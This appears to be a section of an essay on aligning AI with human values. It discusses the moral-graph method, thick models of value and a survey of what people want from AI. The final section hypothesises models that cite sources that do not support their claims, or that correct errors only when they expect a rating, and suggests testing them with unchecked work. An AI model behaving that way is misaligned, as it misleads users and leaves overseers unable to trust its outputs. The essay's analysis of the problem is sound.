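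Klingefjord and colleagues found the winning values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it starts from a value that has support. Suppose people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, so the only arrows run from B to A and from A to D. Counting arrows gives A and D one each. In a common version of PageRank, each value starts with 0.15 points and passes on 85 per cent of its total. B then has 0.15 points, A has 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.28, and D has 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 = 0.39. D wins because its arrow comes from a value that also has support. This method assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B, and Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption needs more testing.

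About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants, and 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values. The method did better on such questions than the public constitution did with similar samples. When asked about their own value, 89 per cent said it had ended up in a fair position. But they had seen only that value and two of its neighbours, so this is weaker evidence that the whole graph was fair, although both this paper and *Full-Stack Alignment* present it that way.

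Some evidence also suggested that the method could find expertise without anyone appointing experts in advance. The researchers identified 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the ranking as more people took part. When the researchers simply counted votes, it fell slightly. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one subject.

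The stories are the weakest part. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants were judging each change from a text that argued for it. It would be useful to know how many would also have approved a story in which the person changed in the opposite direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the results, and that people in other countries might not converge as these Americans did.

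The agreement on abortion was also limited to how a chatbot should talk to a frightened girl. Two people can agree that it should help her find someone wise to confide in and still disagree completely about whether abortion is wrong. The researchers found no agreed answer for about 4 per cent of the conflicts and left those out. A pluralist would expect some such gaps, since there may be no wiser value that keeps everything important about both mercy and justice.

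The card format itself suits intrinsic values quite well. Klingefjord and colleagues allow for anything a person finds "intrinsically beautiful, good, or true". They add that people see attending to these things as part of living well, which sounds like an account of interests. A juror might agree that checking the evidence carefully is part of living well, but she checks it because the defendant could be innocent. Her card would list what she looks for, such as signs that the police have tampered with a statement, so it would keep the focus on the defendant whatever theory of living well the format is based on.

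In 2024 this method collected values but did not yet build them into AI systems. The researchers showed how GPT-4 could use the cards in a conversation about a boy who didn't want to take his Ritalin, but they left training a model for later.

### Thick models of value

Klingefjord, Lowe, Edelman and Gabriel later worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, whose main claim is that developers have to align AI systems and institutions together. A user may want meaningful connection with other people, but a recommender system measures her engagement, its owners count daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each of these measures captures less of what she wanted than the one before. A system can therefore serve its company's goals perfectly and still be bad for her.

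Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would restrict what counts as a value without dictating which values people should have. They compare this to grammar, which limits how people can put a sentence together but not what they can use it to say. They describe four kinds of restriction, which designers can combine:

- Limit the subject. A model could leave out criteria that are only means to something else, such as acquiring wealth.
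- Require a link to real life. A rule counts as a norm only if a community actually practises or accepts it, and a value has to come from someone's experience of moral situations.
- Test for fitness. Honesty might pass because it is useful to many people in many situations, and a principle might pass if people could justify it to each other.
- Require an improvement. A concern for respecting the person you are talking to could improve on both honesty and tact, by explaining when each should come first.

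These restrictions would exclude many slogans and addictions, but they aren't neutral between values. If a norm counts only when a community already accepts it, the first people to object to slavery would have had trouble getting theirs counted. The usefulness test makes it hard to include the value of unseen beauty, because a value that passes only by benefiting people from many points of view looks very much like an interest. The geologist's value would do better under the first restriction, since she doesn't want to save the crystals as a means to anything. Designers who choose among the restrictions are therefore partly deciding whether intrinsic values beyond anyone's interest can be included.

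The paper gives some attractive examples of what thick models might do. A user who says she wants to be healthy may mean that she wants energy and joy in moving, and an assistant could find this out before trying to extend her life. An AI moderator could learn why members of a minority use a slur about themselves, instead of banning them. An organisation could bargain with AI companies on behalf of thousands of users and pay the companies according to how much their products improved the users' lives, by the users' own standards. But Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and the moral graph is their most detailed example. It is too early to say whether such models would work better than a carefully written document.

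### What people ask for

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The answers came from an earlier survey, in which participants were asked to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave and to describe, in two to five sentences, the characteristics it should always have. One researcher sorted the answers using a list of values adapted from psychology, and a second independently sorted a tenth of them. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

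The table gives the categories closest to the four values that pluralists most often say an interest-based account leaves out.

| Value | Closest category in the study | People who asked for it | What the category includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truthful | 729 (49%) | Accuracy, facts, good sources, lack of bias |
| Compassion | Helpful, friendship, love | 348 (23%) | Anything from being helpful or friendly to showing empathy |
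| Justice | Equality, social justice | 173 (12%) | Fairness, inclusion, avoiding discrimination |
| Beauty | World beauty | 0 | No answers |

Truthfulness came far ahead of every other value, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to rely on experts or peer-reviewed research, some wanted it to set out all sides and let them decide, and some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. A system can't always satisfy all of them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale doubt that a single score for good answers could capture such differences. Many people also attached conditions, such as that the AI shouldn't be abusive unless a user expressly asks for it. A choice between two answers doesn't record these conditions.

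The survey doesn't show that nobody cares about beauty. Somebody who loves mountains may see no reason to mention them when asked how a chatbot should behave. Nor does the 49 per cent show that people value truth for its own sake. Someone using an AI to look up train times wants the right ones so that she won't miss her train. The answers averaged 40 words and recorded what came to mind first, and the survey didn't ask people for their reasons. It is good evidence that users want accurate answers and disagree about what accuracy requires, but not about whether they care about anything beyond their own interests.

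A better survey wouldn't settle what AI should do either. Gabriel points out that studying what people choose or believe can't by itself tell us what we ought to do, because they could all be mistaken. The most common kind of objection in the study, raised by 18 per cent of participants, was to AI that tries to influence people's opinions. A developer who followed these participants would still have to decide whether an assistant may try to talk a user out of joining a violent gang.

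### Sounding truthful

A company that knows users want truthfulness can easily train a model to sound truthful by rewarding answers that cite sources and admit uncertainty, which raters can see at a glance. The model might then cite sources that don't support its claims. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, cited by Smart and colleagues, argues that current methods reinforce shallow habits of behaviour and don't give models a real capacity to think about what they ought to do.

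Compassion raises the same problem, though some users don't mind if the compassion is false. One participant in the study by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale wrote that AI has no feelings but that "a false compassion would go a long way". Others found the idea creepy. Of the 229 people who commented on whether AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent didn't.

Counting the values a model expresses in its answers won't show what it would do when expressing them brings no reward. Developers could learn more by giving it work that nobody appears to check. Suppose a model is copying parish registers and finds a wrong surname. If it corrects the name only when it expects a rating, its accuracy depends on approval. If it corrects the name whether or not it expects a rating, the developers have found a stable habit, but they still don't know whether the model cares about truth for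 its own sake or whether it can care about anything.

The habit is enough for the parish register, but not for an AI companion that tells a widower it cares about him, because he may be relying on that being true.
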